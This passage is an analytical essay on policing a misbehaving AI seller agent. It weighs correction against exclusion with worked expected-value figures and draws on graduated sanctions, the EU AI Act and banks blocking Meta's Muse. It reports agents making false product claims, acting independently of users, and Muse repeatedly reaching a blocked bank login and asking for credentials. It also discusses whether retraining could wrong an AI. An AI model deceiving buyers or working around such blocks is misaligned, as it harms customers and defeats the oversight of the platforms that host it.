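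A repair can also fix every agent that shares the fault. If all twelve of the operator's sellers use the same prompt, one edit fixes them all, while a ban on S leaves the other eleven unchanged. But clumsy retraining could make all 400 sellers on S's model worse, which a ban on S would not do. The developer can reduce this risk by trying the retrained model on a few sellers first.

Finally, a corrected agent keeps doing useful work. This matters a lot for the agent that combines parcels for forty small sellers, but very little for one of many agents that sell phone cases.

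### Why exclude first

The marketplace can close S's account today without anyone's help. It can't edit S's prompt or retrain its model, but it can hold S's payments until the operator fixes S. This works well if the operator depends on the marketplace for most of its income, but an operator with a throwaway account will leave.

Repairs are also hard to verify, since S could pass 100 test cases and still make false claims in 3% of its listings. But verifying that a ban has worked is just as hard. A repaired S keeps its name, so the marketplace knows which listings to check, whereas if a banned S returns as a new seller, the marketplace may not know to look.

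The other argument for exclusion is that agents are replaceable. Buyers can get a similar phone case from another seller, but that seller may have the same fault. If the fault is in the weights of S's model, 399 of the 999 remaining sellers share it.

### Twelve months of agent S

A rough calculation shows which of these considerations matter most. All the figures are invented, and the units could be hundreds of dollars.

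- S's honest work is worth 10 a month, or 120 over 12 months.
- The accusation is true with probability 0.9.
- A repair costs 20 and works with probability 0.7. The operator has to pay for it even if S is innocent.
- If the repair fails, S does one month's harm before the marketplace catches and removes it, and does no honest work.
- If the marketplace bans a guilty S, it returns under a new name with probability 0.3 and also does one month's harm. An innocent S does no harm if it returns.

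Suppose one month's harm is 100. The expected value of correction is then made up of:

- Honest work if S was innocent: 0.1 × 120 = 12
- Honest work if S was guilty and the repair works: 0.9 × 0.7 × 120 = 75.6
- Harm if S was guilty and the repair fails: 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27
- The repair: 20

The total is 12 + 75.6 − 27 − 20 = 40.6.

Exclusion loses all of S's work and still leads to harm if S returns, so it yields −0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = −27. Correction is clearly better. But if another seller supplies all the work S would have done, exclusion yields 120 − 27 = 93, which is much better than correction.

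Now suppose one month's harm is 1,000 and nobody can replace S. Correction yields 12 + 75.6 − 270 − 20 = −202.4. If *r* is the probability that a banned S returns, exclusion yields −0.9 × *r* × 1,000, or −900*r*. Exclusion is better than correction only if *r* is below about 0.22.

| Harm in one bad month | Chance that a banned S returns | Correction | Exclusion, no replacement | Exclusion, full replacement |
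|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 40.6 | −27 | 93 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 40.6 | −9 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | −202.4 | −270 | −150 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | −202.4 | −90 | 30 |

Surprisingly, severe harm does not by itself favour exclusion. With a return probability of 0.3, exclusion without a replacement is worse than correction by 67.6, whether the harm is 100 or 1,000. The reason is that the repair fails exactly as often as the ban does, so both policies lead to the same expected harm. In general, exclusion wins when

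0.9 × *H* × (0.3 − *r*) + 120 × *R* > 67.6

where *H* is one month's harm and *R* is the share of S's work that a replacement supplies. Greater harm favours exclusion only if the ban is more likely to hold than the repair. If they are equally likely to hold, exclusion wins when a replacement can supply more than about 56% of the work.

The choice also depends on how often the repair works. With harm of 100, a return probability of 0.3 and no replacement, correction is better if the repair works more than about 36% of the time. With a full replacement, the repair would have to work more than 96% of the time.

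When the harm is 1,000 and a banned S returns with probability 0.3, every option in the table loses money. The marketplace can do better by correcting S and then limiting it to a tenth of its usual trade for a month of probation. Suppose first that any relapse would happen during that month, when it would do 100 in harm instead of 1,000. S's expected honest work is worth 0.73 × (1 + 11 × 10) = 81. Subtracting the expected harm of 27 and the correction cost of 20 leaves a total of 34. If half of the relapses happen only after probation, the total falls to about −87, still much better than the −202.4 for correction without probation.

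### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the operator pays for the repair, buyers suffer the harm, and the marketplace loses only its fees. A marketplace acting in its own interest may therefore choose differently.

It also counts only S, although a repaired prompt might stop eleven other sellers from inventing materials, and a ban might make unrelated operators more careful. A replacement might misbehave as well. The marketplace would probably need more than the assumed month to catch a relapse, because the fault appears only when a product record is blank, and if detection takes three months, the harm triples.

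Averages can also mislead when one outcome is disastrous. With harm of 1,000, correction has a 73% chance of gaining 100 and a 27% chance of losing 1,020. A marketplace that couldn't survive a loss of 1,020 shouldn't decide by the average.

The probabilities matter most here, and they are guesses. A marketplace could estimate its own by recording how many repaired sellers relapse and how many banned operators it later finds under new names. The second figure will be too low because the marketplace won't find every operator who returns.

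### Starting with mild penalties

The marketplace can start with a mild measure and decide later whether to exclude S. Suppose an agent with the fault has a 50% chance of another confirmed false claim in the next month, while an innocent agent has a 5% chance of being wrongly found to have made one. Another finding would raise the probability that S has the fault from 90% to 99%, and a month without one would lower it to 83%. For phone cases, this information is probably worth a month of limited risk.

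Human communities that share a resource often work this way. The political economist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) proposed eight design principles for managing such resources successfully, as the P2P Foundation's *Patterns of Commoning* (2016) recounts. One is graduated sanctions. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* states that people who break the rules are likely to receive penalties that depend on the "seriousness and context" of the offence.

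*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) analysed 91 studies and found that they supported the principles well. This finding is about the principles as a set, so it is weaker evidence for graduated sanctions in particular. Communities that get on well may also need only mild penalties, in which case the mildness would result from their success rather than cause it.

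In an experiment, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) compared strict penalties to ones that grew with a person's record of offences (*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*). Graduated penalties worked better in the long term, according to collective-action.info's *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning*.

Simulation results are more mixed. *Evolving Sustainable Institutions* (Zosh et al.) uses a simulated planner to search for good policies. When the planner could fine agents but not redistribute the money, it arrived at graduated sanctions, but only if the agents used similarity in making their decisions. When it could redistribute the fines, it arrived at draconian sanctions, perhaps because redistributed money stays in the group, so harsh fines cost the group less. When the agents voted for representatives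 instead, they solved the problem fairly well without graduated sanctions.

Together, these studies support starting mildly when an offence is easy to put right. They don't show that gradual escalation is best for every group, and none of them concerned AI agents. The closest evidence from software is the simulation by Blackledge and colleagues, in which choosing the right length of exclusion mattered less when exclusion was graduated.

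### A sequence for agent S

Idowu and colleagues suggest making penalties harsher after repeated violations, or when the evidence is stronger. Their soft, temporary and permanent exclusion can follow an initial demand for correction. The limits and deadlines here are only examples:

| Step | What S can do | Move up if | Move down or out if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction notice | Sell as usual, but with the material field locked | The marketplace confirms another false claim within 90 days, or the operator makes no repair within 14 | The repair passes a test, which ends the restriction |
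| Soft exclusion | Post 50 listings a day, with payments held and no expensive orders | The marketplace confirms another false claim, or finds that the operator hid a change of model or prompt | S completes probation, which restores full access |
| Temporary exclusion | Finish open orders only | Three repairs fail the test, or the operator returns S under a new name | A repair passes the test, which moves S down to soft exclusion |
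| Permanent exclusion | Nothing, and the ban covers the operator | – | New evidence shows that the decision was wrong |

The marketplace could add a minimum period to temporary exclusion as a deterrent, but S should still need a successful repair to return.

Permanent exclusion should be rare. Even for serious misconduct, the World Bank often bars companies from its projects for only a limited time. Idowu and colleagues mention a construction company that the Bank barred for two years for collusion and fraud in an airport project in Madagascar, and another that it barred for four and a half years for collusion and corruption in the Philippines.

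A graduated system is easy to exploit if every seller gets its own first warning. An operator with twelve sellers could make false claims through each of them in turn and receive twelve correction notices. The marketplace should therefore count offences by cause. If S's false claim came from a shared prompt, it should count against every seller that uses the prompt. If a supplier tricked S despite sensible precautions, and the operator fixed the weakness quickly, the claim shouldn't count towards the next step.

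Operators should also gain something by reporting their own agents' faults. Idowu and colleagues borrow this idea from competition law, where the first company to reveal a cartel can escape a fine. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion this way. The marketplace could go no further than a correction notice if an operator reports the fault before any buyer complains, and give less credit for later reports. Without this incentive, an operator that discovers false listings has a good reason to delete them quietly.

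### When to skip steps

The marketplace should remove an agent immediately if one more offence could do severe or irreversible harm. A practical test is whether the payments it is holding for the seller would cover the damage. Held payments can cover refunds on $20 phone cases, but they can't undo a fire caused by a charger with an invented safety certificate. The marketplace should therefore take the charger seller offline on the first credible report. The removal can begin as a quarantine, and the seller can still return after a repair.

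It should also skip the early steps if the operator ordered the conduct. Correction relies on the operator to fix S, but here S was doing what the operator wanted. Suppose the chance of a successful repair falls from 0.7 to 0.2 and one month's harm is 100. Correction then yields 12 + 21.6 − 72 − 20 = −58.4, which is worse than exclusion, which yields −27 even if S is not replaced. The ban has to cover the operator, who could otherwise give the same orders to another agent.

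An operator may write an aggressive prompt without intending the agent to lie. Whoever wrote "Match every attribute your rivals list" may have assumed that S would check the product record. The marketplace could treat a first case like this as carelessness, but an operator that leaves the line in place after a correction notice can no longer claim to have been careless.

### Correction and withdrawal under the EU AI Act

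Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system that breaks the Act can choose to correct or remove it, and doesn't have to attempt a repair first. Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it takes it back from those already using it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause.

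Article 79 of the EU AI Act sets an order for who acts, not for which remedy to try first. If a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it must tell the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Any correction must cover all the affected systems that the company has made available in the EU. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page.

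Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Amendments that took effect in July did not change the Act's general starting date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, but they delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products.

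S probably falls outside both Article 20 and Article 79. Article 20 covers only high-risk systems, and selling phone cases is unlikely to count as a high-risk use. According to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex, the Article 79 procedure applies to high-risk systems, prohibited ones and those that break the transparency rules, if they present a risk.

The amendments also let the EU's AI Office close an investigation by accepting the company's commitments and making them binding. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change materially or the company gave misleading information. A marketplace could copy this procedure. S's operator could promise to check every claimed material against the product record, and the marketplace could reopen the case if the operator dropped the check, switched models or turned out to have lied about the cause.

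### Banks that blocked Muse

In October 2026, several large American banks and brokers went straight to exclusion. *"You don't want rogue agents"* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents log in to or act on customers' accounts. The brokerage Charles Schwab said the same week that it was blocking Meta's Muse from moving clients' money. Citigroup and Bank of America also ruled out letting outside agents move money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

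The banks were not punishing Muse for a particular theft. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, objected that neither the firm nor the client could control the agent and asked, "something could go wrong and who's liable?" McKay (2026) adds in *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* that Schwab was blocking the big agents at most a few dozen times a week.

Reports differ on how much had already gone wrong. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who said some agents in customer accounts had attempted actions that appeared independent of the user's instructions. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions, so they would struggle to say which agents need correcting.

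The calculation for S helps explain the banks' choice. An agent with a customer's password could do a great deal of harm, and a bank has no way to repair Meta's agent. Blocking it is also only a fairly small inconvenience to customers, because they can still make their own transfers. By this calculation, exclusion looks sensible as long as the agent can't get around the block.

A block may not hold completely. Singapore's OCBC has also blocked Muse, but in a test by *The Straits Times*, the agent reached the bank's login page after repeated attempts and asked the user for her credentials. It never got past that page, Faisal (2026) reports in *OCBC Blocks Meta's Muse and Other AI Agents From Its Banking Platform*.

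Most of these banks are also limiting agents more than banning them. JPMorgan supports sharing account data through authorised companies if the customer agrees. Schwab plans to let outside models see balances and do research, but not move money. The models would connect through Schwab's own servers, where it can control the login. Mills reports that most banks have authorised such read-only access or are moving towards it. Idowu and colleagues call this kind of restriction a capability limit, and it leaves agents with the work that does the least harm if it goes wrong.

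Other firms have set different limits. Scalable Capital, a German bank, has let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok since August. The customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. In Canada, some of the biggest banks ban agents while others only limit them, according to Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow*. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* describes smaller American banks that are more welcoming. They may have more to gain from attracting customers who use agents.

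The big banks also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. Schwab has its own assistant, Charley, and JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own service for automatically moving spare money between accounts, according to PYMNTS. These commercial interests are a reason for someone outside the banks to check their security concerns, which may still be valid.

Most proposals for readmitting agents don't involve retraining them. Meta is working with Sierra, a customer service AI company, on a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. These measures address Wurster's question about who pays, and they would make a misbehaving agent easier to trace. They wouldn't make the agent less likely to misbehave, so a bank that lets agents move money will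 still need to limit the amount.

### Whether a remedy could wrong the agent

The discussion so far considers only the harm S could cause. If S had interests, the remedy chosen could also harm it. People disagree about whether any AI system has interests and about what would follow if one did.

Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots are tools, and that people shouldn't build robots they would owe anything to. On this view, the marketplace needs to consider only the people affected. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally, and that companies should start preparing for it. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024), discuss how making such a system safe could involve mistreating it. Retraining could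 be one such method, because it changes what a system is disposed to want without its consent.

A ban from one marketplace seems much less serious than retraining, because it leaves S's weights untouched and the operator can use S elsewhere. Deleting the only copy of a model would be more serious, but no marketplace can do that to a model that 400 sellers share. So concern for S's interests, if S has any, would count more against retraining than against exclusion, whereas for people exclusion usually seems worse than correction.

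The uncertainty doesn't justify leaving a harmful agent at work, since even a person's interests don't entitle them to defraud buyers. It does support precautions that take little effort, such as editing the prompt before resorting to retraining, and keeping a copy of the old weights. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A saved copy is useful even if S has no interests, because the developer can compare it with the retrained version and restore it if the retraining goes wrong.
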